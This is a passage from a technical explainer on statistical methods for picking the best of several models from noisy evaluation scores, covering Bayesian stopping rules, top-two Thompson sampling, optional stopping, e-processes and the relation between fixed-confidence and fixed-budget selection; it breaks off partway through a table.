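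Early variance estimates can be badly wrong. With three scores, the sample variance is less than a tenth of the true variance about 10% of the time, and among eight candidates this is more likely than not to happen to at least one. With six scores, the chance for a single model is below 1%. Branke and colleagues found that a small first batch let some runs stop after very few samples because the estimated variance was misleadingly low. In their tests, a larger first batch used more samples overall at modest confidence levels but fewer at high ones.

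The normal assumption is also only approximate for scores with limits, such as accuracy, which can't go above 100%. Moss and colleagues tried a logit transformation, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. It made a negligible difference on their task, but they kept it as an option for other tasks.

Comparing models by training runs can take far fewer evaluations than comparing them by single benchmark items, because each run's score already averages over many items. In a simulated example from Moss and colleagues, the two best models have mean accuracies of 0.71 and 0.70, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the observed values match the true ones, separating these two models at the 99% level takes about 11 runs each when the standard deviation is known, and about 15 when it has to be estimated from the runs.

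### Computing the probability

For two models, a normal approximation is often enough. With more models, and especially with t distributions, there is no simple formula for the probability that a given mean is the largest. Moss and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw one value for each model's mean from its posterior, record which model has the highest value, and repeat many times. A model's posterior probability of being best is approximately the share of draws in which it has the highest value. If model A has the highest value in 7,800 of 10,000 draws, its estimated probability is 0.78.

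With 10,000 draws, an estimate near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.002. This error favours early stopping if the procedure checks often, because the run ends the first time an estimate happens to land above the threshold. Eckman and Henderson suggest using the draws only as a first check and computing the probability exactly when the estimate passes. When the posteriors are independent, the exact calculation needs only one integral:

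> P(model i is best) = ∫ f_i(x) × [product over all other models j of F_j(x)] dx

Here f_i is the posterior density of model i's mean, and F_j(x) is the posterior probability that model j's mean is below x. The integral takes the chance that every other model's mean is lower than model i's and averages it over the possible values of model i's mean. With unknown variances, computing it took Eckman and Henderson an average of 0.04 seconds for ten candidates and 0.17 seconds for 1,000. That time is negligible compared with a training run. It could be a burden if each evaluation is a single quick benchmark item, but the experimenter can then check after every batch of items instead.

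The integral no longer works when the models answer the same items, because their scores are then correlated. Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, developed a stopping rule for this case. Every candidate works through the same list of test cases in the same order, though some may get further than others. The rule treats the scores as jointly normal with unknown correlations and estimates the probability that each rival beats the leader. It stops when

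> 1 − (sum of these probabilities over all rivals) ≥ 1 − δ

The left-hand side is at most the leader's probability of being best, because the sum counts a case more than once when several rivals beat the leader in it. The posterior has no exact formula when correlations are unknown and candidates have different numbers of scores, so Görder and Kolonko use an approximation. In their tests, the resulting errors stayed well below the limits they had set.

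If A's and B's answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The probability that A is better then reaches 0.95 after about 1,120 items each instead of about 2,250.

### Why Thompson sampling stops late

The procedure still needs an allocation rule. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one value for each model's mean from its posterior and evaluates the model with the highest draw. It therefore picks each model with probability equal to its posterior probability of being best. It works well when the aim is to maximize the reward earned during sampling, because it soon concentrates its evaluations on good models.

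For identifying the best model, Thompson sampling evaluates the leader too often. Once the leader has a 0.95 probability of being best, the method evaluates another model only about once in 20 steps. The remaining doubt is about the difference between the leader and its rivals, and more scores for the leader can't remove the uncertainty about a rival. Suppose B has answered only 1,000 items and the observed accuracies of A and B are again 0.80 and 0.78. Even if A's accuracy were known to be exactly 0.80, the probability that A is better would be only 0.94, so testing A on more items couldn't raise it to 0.95.

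Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proposed a modification called top-two Thompson sampling. It first draws a leader as Thompson sampling does. With probability β, it evaluates the leader. Otherwise, it keeps drawing from the posterior until a different model ranks best, and evaluates this challenger instead. Moss and colleagues use β = 1/2, so they evaluate the leader or the challenger with equal probability.

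The next table shows how the two methods choose when A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005.

| Model | Posterior probability of being best | Chance of evaluation, Thompson sampling | Chance of evaluation, top-two with β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.950 | 95% | 50% |
| B | 0.045 | 4.5% | 45% |
| C | 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% |

Top-two sampling evaluates B and C ten times as often, and still gives B nine times as many evaluations as C. The redrawing step divides the evaluations that don't go to the leader among its rivals, roughly in proportion to their chances of being best, so clearly weak models get few evaluations.

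Russo compared Thompson sampling with its top-two version on five options with success rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The two methods were about equally fast at reaching low confidence levels. To reach 0.95 confidence, Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version, and to reach 0.99 it needed over 250% more. By the time the top-two version reached 0.999, about half its measurements had gone to the best option and most of the rest to the second-best option.

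Russo's theory explains why the difference grows. The posterior probability that some other model is best shrinks exponentially with the number of evaluations under top-two sampling, but only polynomially under Thompson sampling. His proof excluded some common priors, but *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification* (Shang, de Heide and colleagues, 2019) extended the exponential result to Beta posteriors and to normal scores with a known variance. Neither proof covers the t posterior that Moss and colleagues use, which treats the variances as unknown.

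### Choosing the leader's share

In the long run, β is the fraction of all evaluations that go to the best model. The ideal fraction is close to one half when there is only one serious rival and the variances are similar, because the uncertainty about both models matters equally. It is less than half when there are many close rivals, since each rival needs enough evaluations of its own.

For normal scores with equal variances, the formula in Shang and colleagues' paper shows how many extra evaluations a poor choice of β requires. If nine rivals all trail the best model by the same amount, the ideal β, the best model's share of evaluations, is one quarter. Using one half instead takes 25% more evaluations to reach a very high confidence level. Russo proved that β = 1/2 always achieves at least half the best possible exponent, so it never needs more than about twice as many evaluations as the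 ideal β. Adjusting β during the run can achieve the best exponent, but Russo considered his own method for doing so complex. For a handful of models, one half is a sensible default.

### T3C, a cheaper way to find the challenger

Top-two Thompson sampling can take a long time to find a challenger. If the leader has a posterior probability of 0.95 of being the best model, it takes an average of 20 draws to get one in which another model is best. At 0.999, it takes 1,000.

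Shang and colleagues avoid the redrawing with a variant called T3C, short for top-two transportation cost. T3C draws the leader as before, but calculates the challenger directly. For normal scores with a known variance σ², it computes for each rival with a lower average

> cost = (leader's average − rival's average)² / (2σ² × (1/n_leader + 1/n_rival))

and takes the rival with the lowest cost. A rival whose average is at least as high as the leader's has a cost of zero. The posterior probability that a rival is better than the leader is roughly exp(−cost), so the lowest cost belongs to the most plausible challenger.

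The cost depends on how far behind a rival is and how well its mean is known. Suppose A and B have answered 3,000 items each and C only 50, with observed accuracies of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. With a common variance of 0.18, B's cost is about 1.7 and C's about 1.4. T3C would choose C as the challenger to A, even though C is five times as far behind as B. A few more items for C would raise its cost above B's, and T3C would then choose B.

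On a problem with five candidates, T3C took an average of 0.016 milliseconds per step and top-two Thompson sampling took 0.23 milliseconds, about 14 times as long. The two methods needed a similar number of evaluations. Both times are negligible when an evaluation is a training run or a call to a large language model, so the saving matters mainly when evaluations are very fast.

The saving can also disappear if the procedure already computes every model's posterior probability for the stopping check, because it can then draw a challenger directly from those probabilities, excluding the leader, without redrawing. Shang and colleagues avoided that computation in their experiments by using a different stopping rule, which ends the run when the evidence against even the most plausible challenger is strong enough.

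### Stopping when the choice is good enough

Eckman and Henderson argue that it is hard to justify using a lot of compute to resolve differences with no practical importance. Ranking and selection researchers have two alternatives to the probability of being best, both computed from the same posterior.

One is the posterior probability of good selection. The experimenter sets a tolerance ε, and the run ends when some model satisfies

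> P(model's mean ≥ best mean − ε, given the scores) ≥ 1 − δ

When ε is zero, the rule is the same as the original. When ε is positive, the model most likely to be good enough may not have the highest posterior mean, because that likelihood also depends on the uncertainty about each mean. Eckman and Henderson show that only models whose posterior means are within ε of the highest can reach a probability of one half, so the others need no checking. *Bayesian Procedures for Selecting Subsets of Acceptable Alternatives* (Zhao, 2025) extends this approach from choosing one model to choosing a set of acceptable ones.

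The other alternative is the expected opportunity cost, also called simple regret, which measures how much the choice is likely to lose:

> expected opportunity cost = average of (best mean − chosen model's mean) over the posterior

The run ends when the leader's expected opportunity cost falls below a limit the experimenter has set. The leader is the model with the highest posterior mean, and the rule needs to check only that model because its expected opportunity cost is always the lowest. The Monte Carlo draws from the original rule can be used to estimate this cost. The loss in each draw is the highest drawn mean minus the leader's drawn mean, and the estimate is the average loss. Chick and colleagues still class such a rule as a fixed-confidence procedure, because the experimenter sets the required quality in advance and doesn't weigh it against the cost of sampling.

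The table compares the criteria for A and B, with observed accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78 throughout.

| Items each | Probability that A is best | Probability that A is within one point of the best | Expected opportunity cost of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 points |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.32 points |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.13 points |
| 2,250 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.025 points |
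| 4,500 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.003 points |

A tolerance of one point cuts the evaluations needed to reach 95% by more than half. For the opportunity-cost rule, Eckman and Henderson consider it reasonable to set the limit to the tolerance times the permitted error probability. With a tolerance of two points and an error probability of 5%, the limit is 0.1 points. The run would then stop at about 1,150 items each, when the probability that A is best is only 0.88. The 12% chance that B is better matters little because B's expected lead in that case is less than a point.

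Branke and colleagues compared stopping rules in simulations with two candidates and normally distributed scores. For the same error probability, the opportunity-cost rule needed the fewest samples on average, followed by the rule based on the probability of being best, and then a fixed budget. The order was the same for the other Bayesian allocation rules they tried.

Opportunity cost is harder to compute exactly. With 100 candidates and unknown variances, each check took Eckman and Henderson about four seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the probability of good selection. Earlier procedures avoided the exact calculation by using a quick upper bound, the sum of the expected losses to each rival. This bound overstates the loss when several rivals are close, so the run continues longer than necessary.

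Eckman and Henderson measured the waste in simulations with 100 candidates. Under Thompson sampling, exact checks of the opportunity cost saved an average of 4% of the samples when few candidates were close to the best and 39% when many were. Exact checks of the probability of good selection saved almost none. Screening with 10,000 Monte Carlo draws before each exact calculation kept nearly all the savings in samples and cut the checking time to about a tenth.

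They also tried stopping on the Monte Carlo estimate alone. At that point, the exact opportunity cost was within the limit in 72% of runs and only slightly above it in the rest. When scores are correlated, the exact integrals don't apply, and they consider this small loss of rigour worth the saving.

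## Does stopping at 95% mean being right 95% of the time?

A rule that stops at a posterior probability of 0.95 is right 95% of the time on average over many selection tasks, provided that the prior and the noise model are correct. For a particular set of models, it can be wrong more often. If the two best models are nearly tied, it can return the wrong one almost half the time.

### The average over the prior

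The average guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Imagine many selection tasks in which the true means come from the prior and the scores follow the noise model. Each run ends when some model's posterior probability of being best is at least 0.95, and the procedure returns that model. This posterior probability is, by definition, the chance that the returned model is best given all the scores so far. Averaging over every way the scores could have turned out gives

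> P(right choice) = average of P(right choice | scores at stopping) ≥ 0.95

because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.95 cannot be lower than 0.95. As with the posterior itself, neither the number of checks nor the allocation rule matters. But the argument does assume that every run ends. If the experimenter caps the number of evaluations, the 95% applies only to the runs that reach the threshold.

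Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, checked the same property by simulation for a related problem, deciding whether an effect is zero. The true effect size was 0 in half the runs and 0.4 in the other half. Among runs whose posterior odds after ten observations were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, the effect was 0 in 3,072 and 0.4 in 858, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He then let each run continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. About 58% of runs reached 10 to 1, and the posterior odds still matched the actual proportions. They also matched when he drew a new effect size for each run from the normal distribution used as the prior.

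### Nearly tied models

For a fixed set of means, repeated checks raise the error rate just as they do in a significance test. With two models and a flat prior, the leader's posterior probability reaches 0.975 when its lead is 1.96 standard errors. An ordinary two-sided significance test at the 5% level has the same threshold. *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* lists how often such a test finds a difference where none exists:

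| Number of checks | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| no limit | 100% |

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 0.8000 and 0.7999. In any run of practical length they are almost indistinguishable, so nearly half the runs that stop return the weaker one. After 50 checks, about 16% of all runs have returned the weaker model, although the posterior probability at each stop suggests an error rate of at most 2.5%. If evaluation continues until every run has stopped, the error rate approaches 50% as the gap between the models shrinks to zero.

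The problem also arises when the models are less closely matched. Suppose an experimenter compares only A and B from the running example, whose accuracies differ by two points. Once each model has answered 50 items, the experimenter checks the results after every item and stops when the posterior probability that one model is better reaches 0.95. Under the normal approximation, the run ends after an average of about 1,000 items per model and returns B, the less accurate model, about 13% of the time. Many of these errors come from early checks, when a lead of 13 points is enough to stop.

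Near-ties are rare under a flat prior, so these errors barely affect the average. If all accuracies between 0 and 1 are equally likely, two models are within two percentage points of each other only about 4% of the time. Most pairs are much further apart, and for them the rule is right far more than 95% of the time. But a shortlist of strong models contains many close pairs. A laboratory whose two best candidates were always two percentage points apart would choose wrongly about 13% of the time.

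A prior concentrated on small gaps prevents most of the early mistakes. If the prior for the gap between A and B is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of two points, the lead needed to stop after 50 items each rises from 13 points to 56. The prior lengthens an accurate run only modestly. If the observed accuracies equal the true ones, the posterior probability reaches 0.95 at about 2,900 items each instead of 2,250.

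### The dispute over optional stopping

"Optional stopping" means checking the data and then deciding whether to collect more. Two groups of researchers had found that it changes how often Bayesian analyses give strong evidence for a false conclusion. In his reply, Rouder accepted that the distribution of results changes, but he thought the right test was whether posterior odds still accurately express what one should believe after seeing the data. His simulations show that they do, provided the true effects are drawn from the prior.

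De Heide and Grünwald, in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), object to that condition. Most analysts use default priors, which they choose for convenience and not because they expect true effects to follow them. Rouder's check has limited relevance for some default priors and is undefined for others. The flat prior that Moss and colleagues use for mean scores has a similar problem. It spreads equal weight over the whole number line, so nobody can draw a true mean from it and compute the average error.

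De Heide and Grünwald also examine strong calibration, a stricter property that requires the stated odds to be accurate for particular parameter values, not only on average over the prior. They find that this property fails under optional stopping for every default prior except a special type for nuisance parameters (unknowns that the analyst needs but isn't interested in) shared by the models. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) attributes part of the disagreement to the phrase "handle optional stopping", which can refer to any of three properties that a method can have separately: a result that doesn't depend on the stopping rule, calibration, and control of error rates.

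The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics. For model selection, the right criterion depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. A company that picks models every week and has a realistic prior can reasonably care about its overall success rate. Someone publishing a claim that one named model beats another needs a guarantee for those two models.

*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) sorts the common methods for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users, into three tiers by what they guarantee. In the lowest tier, the posterior is a valid update of the prior, but nothing limits the error rate. Stopping when the posterior probability passes 0.95 belongs to this tier. In the paper's simulations with a flat prior, it produces exactly the same false positives as repeated significance testing. Many commercial platforms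 work this way by default.

Methods in the middle tier use a Bayes factor to decide when to stop. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. An experimenter who declares a difference only when the Bayes factor against "no difference" exceeds 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever declaring one falsely, however often they check. This guarantee requires a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, so a flat prior over the whole number line doesn't qualify.

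The top tier keeps the Bayes factor rule but estimates the prior from at least 200 past experiments in the same programme. This also controls the false discovery rate, the share of declared differences that are not real. A 5% limit on false positives doesn't ensure a low false discovery rate. If 30% of tests involve a real effect and the method detects 85% of those, about 12% of declared differences are false. The estimated prior can mislead if the archive contains only successful experiments or mixes programmes with very different effects, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. An archive of past model comparisons could supply the prior for small gaps described above, but that prior would have the same weaknesses.

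### A stricter posterior threshold

Stopping on the posterior can be δ-correct, and so limit the error for every set of true means, but the threshold has to be much higher than 1 − δ. Russo's analysis of top-two sampling left open how many evaluations the method needs when it also has to stop with a guaranteed error rate. Shang and colleagues answered this for normally distributed scores with a known, common variance. With N models and n evaluations so far, their rule stops when the largest posterior probability of being best reaches

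> c(n, δ) = 1 − (1/√(2π)) × exp(−(√d + 1/√2)²)

where

> d(n, δ) = 4 ln(4 + ln n) + 2C(½ ln((N − 1)/δ))

The function C comes from *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2018). It has no simple formula, but C(x) is roughly x + ln x for large x.

The quantity d is the amount of evidence the leader must have against every rival. The procedure can return the wrong model only if it at some point has that much evidence that an inferior model beats the best one. Kaufmann and Koolen's result limits the probability of this happening at any n to δ/(N − 1) for each inferior model, so the total probability across all N − 1 of them is at most δ. The term 4 ln(4 + ln n) keeps this limit valid however many times the procedure checks. It grows slowly, from about 9.6 at a thousand evaluations to 11.5 at a million.

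The error guarantee holds for any allocation rule. Shang and colleagues also proved that, as δ approaches zero, top-two Thompson sampling and T3C use the fewest evaluations possible on average for a given share of evaluations going to the best model. This second result requires all the means to be different.

Their rule closely resembles one from Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, which uses no prior. For each pair of models, it compares how well the data fit the assumption that A is at least as good as B with how well they fit the reverse. The logarithm of this generalised likelihood ratio has a simple form for right-or-wrong answers. If A has answered n_A items with observed accuracy p_A, and B has answered n_B with a lower observed accuracy p_B, then

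> Z(A, B) = n_A × kl(p_A, p̄) + n_B × kl(p_B, p̄)

Here p̄ is the accuracy of both models' answers pooled together, and kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how poorly an accuracy of q explains an observed accuracy of p. The run ends when the leader's Z against every rival exceeds

> ln(2n(N − 1)/δ)

With normally distributed scores, Z equals the transportation cost that T3C uses to find a challenger, so a high posterior probability for the leader means a high Z against every rival. Shang and colleagues prove that Z > d is also a δ-correct stopping rule, and they used this version in their experiments.

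### E-processes

Another way to allow unlimited checking is to keep a running score of the evidence that rarely becomes large by chance. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, define an e-process for a hypothesis as a score that is never negative, starts at an expected value of at most 1, and does not rise on average while the hypothesis is true. One can think of it as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck:

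> P(the score ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c, if the hypothesis is true

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting after reaching c dollars. The average final wealth is still at most one dollar, so the probability of finishing with c dollars can't exceed 1/c. With c = 20, the limit is 5%. Since the inequality covers the whole run, the experimenter can check after every item, stop for any reason, or continue past the planned end.

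A Bayes factor against a single fully specified hypothesis is an e-process, which is why Schultzberg and Frånberg's middle tier works. For two models with normal scores and equal numbers of evaluations, they give a formula for the Bayes factor against an exact tie:

> Bayes factor = (1 + r)^(−1/2) × exp(z² × r / (2(1 + r)))

Here z is the observed lead in standard errors, V is the standard deviation of a normal prior for the gap, and r is V² divided by the squared standard error of the lead. As the data accumulate, r grows and the first factor shrinks, so the same z is weaker evidence. With V set to five points in the running example, a Bayes factor of 20 requires a lead of 3.1 standard errors at 500 items each and 3.5 at 50,000. Under a flat prior, the 0.95 posterior rule requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors at any sample size, and chance eventually produces a lead that large between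 any two equal models.

The limit also has to hold when B is better than A, not just when they are exactly tied. A one-sided Bayes factor ensures this by keeping only the half of the prior in which A leads, so the score falls on average if B is better. Once A is well ahead, the one-sided version is about twice the ordinary Bayes factor.

Polson and colleagues point out that when the hypothesis includes many possibilities and the analyst averages over them with a prior, the Bayes factor's guarantee holds only for that average. An e-process that holds for every possibility needs a different construction. This matters when answers are scored right or wrong, because two models can tie at any accuracy and the variance of the scores depends on that accuracy. The normal formula avoids the issue by treating the variance as known. PACE, a selection method for language models, also uses e-processes.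 Kaufmann and Koolen's proof relies on the same idea, building one such process for each model and multiplying them together.

### The price of a guarantee for every set of means

Garivier and Kaufmann prove a lower limit on the cost of any δ-correct procedure:

> average number of evaluations ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

At δ = 0.05, the second factor is 2.65. T* depends on the true means and measures how hard it is to rule out the most similar set of means with a different winner. In the running example, that alternative has A and B close to 0.79, with B slightly ahead. A δ-correct procedure must meet its error guarantee there too, so it can't stop until the data clearly favour the true means over that alternative.

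Under the normal approximation, the minimum is about 8,900 evaluations: 4,400 each for A and B, 90 for C and 20 for D. Shang and colleagues quote a simpler version of the bound, with ln(1/(3δ)) in place of kl(δ, 1 − δ), which gives about 3,150 each for A and B. That is still more than the roughly 1,000 that the 0.95 posterior rule uses on average when comparing A and B.

The table compares several stopping rules for the four-model example at δ = 0.05. Every figure except the minimum, which is an average, shows when the rule would stop if the observed accuracies equalled the true ones. Z would then be about 0.0006 times the number of items per model.

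| Stopping rule | Lead required, in standard errors | Items each for A and B | Guarantee for every set of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of 0.95, flat prior | 1.6 | 2,250 | no |
| Minimum for any δ-correct procedure | – | 4,400 | – |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold ln((1 + ln n)/δ) | 3.3 | 8,900 | no |
| One-sided e-process, V = 5 points | 3.4 | 9,300 | yes, for normal scores and equal numbers of items |
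| Likelihood ratio, Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold | 5.6 | 25,900 | yes, for right-or-wrong answers |
| Likelihood ratio, Shang and colleagues' threshold d | 6.0 | 30,000 | yes, for normal scores |
| Posterior probability, Shang and colleagues' threshold c | 6.7 | 38,000 | yes, for normal scores |

Shang and colleagues' threshold d is about 18.1. Replacing C(x) with x + ln x would reduce the requirement to about 27,000 items per model, but that approximation is too low for the moderate values of x in this example. The posterior version is even stricter, since the probability that A is not the best model must fall below about eight in a trillion before sampling stops. The extra 8,000 items per model result from the loose bound on the tail of the normal distribution used to convert d to c.

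The likelihood ratio version needs about 25,600 more items per model than the minimum, and most of that excess is also avoidable. The e-process gives a valid guarantee with 20,700 fewer items per model, which removes about four-fifths of the excess. Its threshold in the table is 60, not 20, because each of the three rivals gets a third of the tolerated error. The number of items it needs doesn't depend much on the prior. With V at 2 points it needs about 8,400 per model, and with V at 20 points about 11,700. Not all of the reduction comes from a tighter proof, since Shang and colleagues' threshold works for any allocation rule, while this e-process requires A and B to answer the same number of items.

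Researchers often use a lower threshold in experiments, ln((1 + ln n)/δ), which has not been proven. Garivier and Kaufmann found even this threshold too cautious in their simulations. Jourdan and Degenne (2022), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a UCB-based Top Two Algorithm*, used it with δ = 0.1 and report error rates several orders of magnitude below 0.1. Their main test had 5,000 random problems with ten candidates each. The best candidate always led by at least 0.1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

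Tests like these provide little information about near-ties, where the error is largest. When two models are equal, the lower threshold rises slightly too slowly, so random variation eventually crosses it and the threshold can't be strictly δ-correct. But this failure becomes serious only after an enormous number of evaluations, so the threshold may be adequate for an experimenter who accepts an error rate slightly above the stated limit. Jourdan and Degenne also give a proven threshold slightly lower than d, but it would save only about 300 items per model here.

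### When near-ties dominate the cost

A δ-correct procedure must separate even nearly identical models, so the number of evaluations it needs can be infinite on average when the true means come from a prior. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki, 2024) proves this for every δ-correct procedure when scores are normal with known variances and the means have normal priors. This includes procedures that are close to optimal for each fixed set of means.

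Almost every run ends after a finite number of evaluations, but a few are so long that the average is infinite. When the gap between the two best models is small, halving it halves the chance that they are that close but quadruples the evaluations needed to separate them. Each halving therefore contributes about twice as much to the average as the one before, so the total has no limit.

Jang and colleagues therefore study the weaker guarantee from the start of this section, an error of at most δ on average over the prior. A procedure can meet this guarantee without resolving near-ties. Suppose two models' accuracies are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that they are within five points of each other a little less than 10% of the time. A procedure that tossed a coin in those cases and was always right in the others would have an average error just under 5%. It would also toss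 a coin to choose between A and B in the running example.

Giving up on small gaps makes the average number of evaluations finite, but that number still rises quickly as δ falls. To keep the average error below δ, the procedure can guess only when the gap is smaller than a cutoff roughly proportional to δ. Gaps just above the cutoff account for most of the evaluations. They occur with probability proportional to δ and take on the order of 1/δ² evaluations each, so the average grows like 1/δ. Jang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for small δ. Reducing the tolerated error from 5% to 1% therefore multiplies the average number of evaluations by about five, whereas Garivier and Kaufmann's minimum for one fixed set of means rises by only about 70%.

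The ordinary 0.95 posterior rule satisfies the average guarantee but doesn't avoid the compute problem. For two models with normal scores, a rough calculation suggests that the share of runs still going after n evaluations falls only like n^(−3/4), slowly enough that the average number of evaluations is also infinite. The rule stops early on many near-ties, often with the wrong model, but the remaining runs can last extremely long.

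Jang and colleagues' procedure eliminates models in stages. It also stops once the data show that the remaining models are too close to be worth separating, and returns one of them. The average compute it uses is within a logarithmic factor of their lower bound.

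## Is one formulation harder than the other?

Apart from logarithmic factors, fixed-budget selection takes no more evaluations than fixed-confidence selection. Balagopalan and colleagues proved this in 2026 by converting fixed-confidence procedures into fixed-budget ones. Converting in the other direction is harder, because a fixed-budget procedure can return an answer without evidence that it is right.

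### A common measure

Balagopalan and colleagues compare the two formulations by their sample complexity, the number of evaluations a procedure needs before its choice is right with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed-confidence procedure this is the stopping time, and for a fixed-budget procedure it is the smallest budget that brings the error probability down to δ.

For an error bound of the form F × exp(−T/H), that budget is H × ln(F/δ), the formula used earlier for successive rejects. If the bound holds only above some minimum budget, T must also be at least that minimum. Making the error bound ten times smaller adds H × ln 10 evaluations, or about 11,500 when H is 5,000.

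In the four-model example, sequential halving that keeps all scores reaches a 5% error at about 6,000 evaluations, while every δ-correct procedure needs at least 8,900 on average. The fixed budget looks easier here, but this is one problem at one error level, and earlier research found evidence on both sides.

### Mixed evidence before 2026

*Best Arm Identification* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, 2012) proposed UGapE, which uses the same allocation rule for both formulations. It keeps a confidence interval for each model's mean and calculates how far each model could fall short of its best rival. If A's interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84 and B's from 0.75 to 0.81, A could fall short by at most 0.81 − 0.76 = 0.05, and B by at most 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09. UGapE therefore provisionally selects A, then evaluates either A or the rival with the highest upper limit, whichever has the wider interval.

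The fixed-confidence version stops when the largest possible loss is below a tolerance, and the fixed-budget version stops when the budget runs out. Gabillon and colleagues proved guarantees for both that depend on the same sum of inverse squared gaps, which suggested that the two problems were equally hard. But the fixed-budget version, like UCB-E, needs to know that sum to set the width of its intervals. Gabillon and colleagues left open whether the problems are still equally hard when that sum is unknown.

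For two models, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, could compare the formulations exactly as δ approaches zero. With normally distributed scores of known, equal variance σ², both require about

> (8σ²/gap²) × ln(1/δ) evaluations

This was surprising because stopping early saves many evaluations in a simpler problem. If the experimenter knows the two means but not which model has which, a sequential test needs on average only a quarter as many evaluations as a fixed-size test.

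The saving disappears when the means are unknown because a fixed-confidence procedure then has to rule out more possibilities. If A and B are known to have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78 in some order, the only alternative is the reverse order, in which each accuracy differs by 0.02. If the accuracies are unknown, the procedure must also rule out a closer alternative, in which both are near 0.79 and B is slightly ahead. Each accuracy then differs by only 0.01, and detecting half the difference takes four times as many evaluations. A fixed-budget procedure that compares averages has the same error whether or not the experimenter knows the means.

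The ratio between the two requirements approaches 1 only slowly as δ falls. To choose between A and B with a 5% probability of error, a fixed budget of about 4,500 evaluations is enough, while a δ-correct procedure needs at least 8,800 on average. For an error probability of one in a million, the figures are about 37,500 and 45,800.

For right-or-wrong answers, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a fixed budget requires fewer evaluations than fixed confidence, even in the limit. The difference is negligible for A and B. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, their theory implies that fixed confidence needs about 10% more evaluations, but this figure assumes that the fixed-budget test uses the best allocation for that particular pair, which an experimenter would not know.

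### An extra logarithm for fixed budgets

Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, found a case that favours fixed confidence. Researchers had widely expected that a good fixed-budget procedure could achieve an error of about exp(−T/H) without knowing H. Carpentier and Locatelli proved that every procedure does worse on at least one problem, where its error is at least of the order of

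> exp(−constant × T / (H × ln N))

The required budget then grows like H × ln N × ln(1/δ). A fixed-confidence procedure needs only about H × ln(1/δ) when δ is small, and it does not require H as an input.

The proof uses a family of N problems. In the base problem, model 1 has an accuracy of 0.5 and the others are slightly worse. In each of the other problems, one of the weaker models is as far above 0.5 as it was below, which makes it the best. The only way to detect this change is to evaluate that model. If the models' distances from 0.5 are proportional to 2, 3, 4 and so on, reaching an error of exp(−T/H) on problem i takes a share of the budget roughly proportional to 1/i. These shares add up to about ln N times the budget, so a fixed-budget procedure cannot reach that error on every problem. A fixed-confidence procedure can run longer when the problem turns out to be hard.

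*On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) points out that this worst-case result holds for at least one problem in a family of N, so it does not imply that every problem requires the extra compute.

### Converting fixed confidence to fixed budget

Balagopalan and colleagues start with a conversion that assumes too much knowledge. Suppose that, on the problem at hand, a δ-correct procedure stops within

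> g × ln(1/δ) + w evaluations

with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the experimenter knows g and w. Given a budget T, the experimenter picks the δ for which this expression equals T and runs the procedure. If it has not stopped when the budget runs out, the experimenter returns an arbitrary model. The procedure can fail by stopping with the wrong answer or by not stopping in time. Each has a probability of at most δ, so the total error is at most 2δ.

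With g = 400 and w = 100, a budget of about 1,580 is enough for a 5% error probability, and a budget of 8,000 brings it below six in a billion. In practice, g and w depend on the unknown gaps, so the experimenter doesn't know which δ to pick.

Their algorithm FC2FB, short for "fixed confidence to fixed budget", gets around this by trying several values of δ. It takes a base error rate δ₀, such as 1/2, and a number Q that controls how many stages there are. The steps are:

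1. Divide the budget equally among M stages, where M is log₂(T/Q) rounded down.
2. In the first stage, run the fixed-confidence procedure with the strictest error limit, δ₀ raised to the power 2^(M − 1).
3. If the procedure stops within the stage's budget, return its answer and end the run.
4. Otherwise cut it off, discard its scores and start again with a looser limit, the square root of the previous one.
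5. If no stage finishes, return an arbitrary model.

With T = 8,000, Q = 500 and δ₀ = 1/2, there are four stages of 2,000 evaluations each. The last column of the table uses g = 400 and w = 100, values that are not available to FC2FB.

| Stage | Error limit δ | Stage budget | Evaluations that suffice with probability 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/256 | 2,000 | 2,318 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 2,000 | 1,209 |
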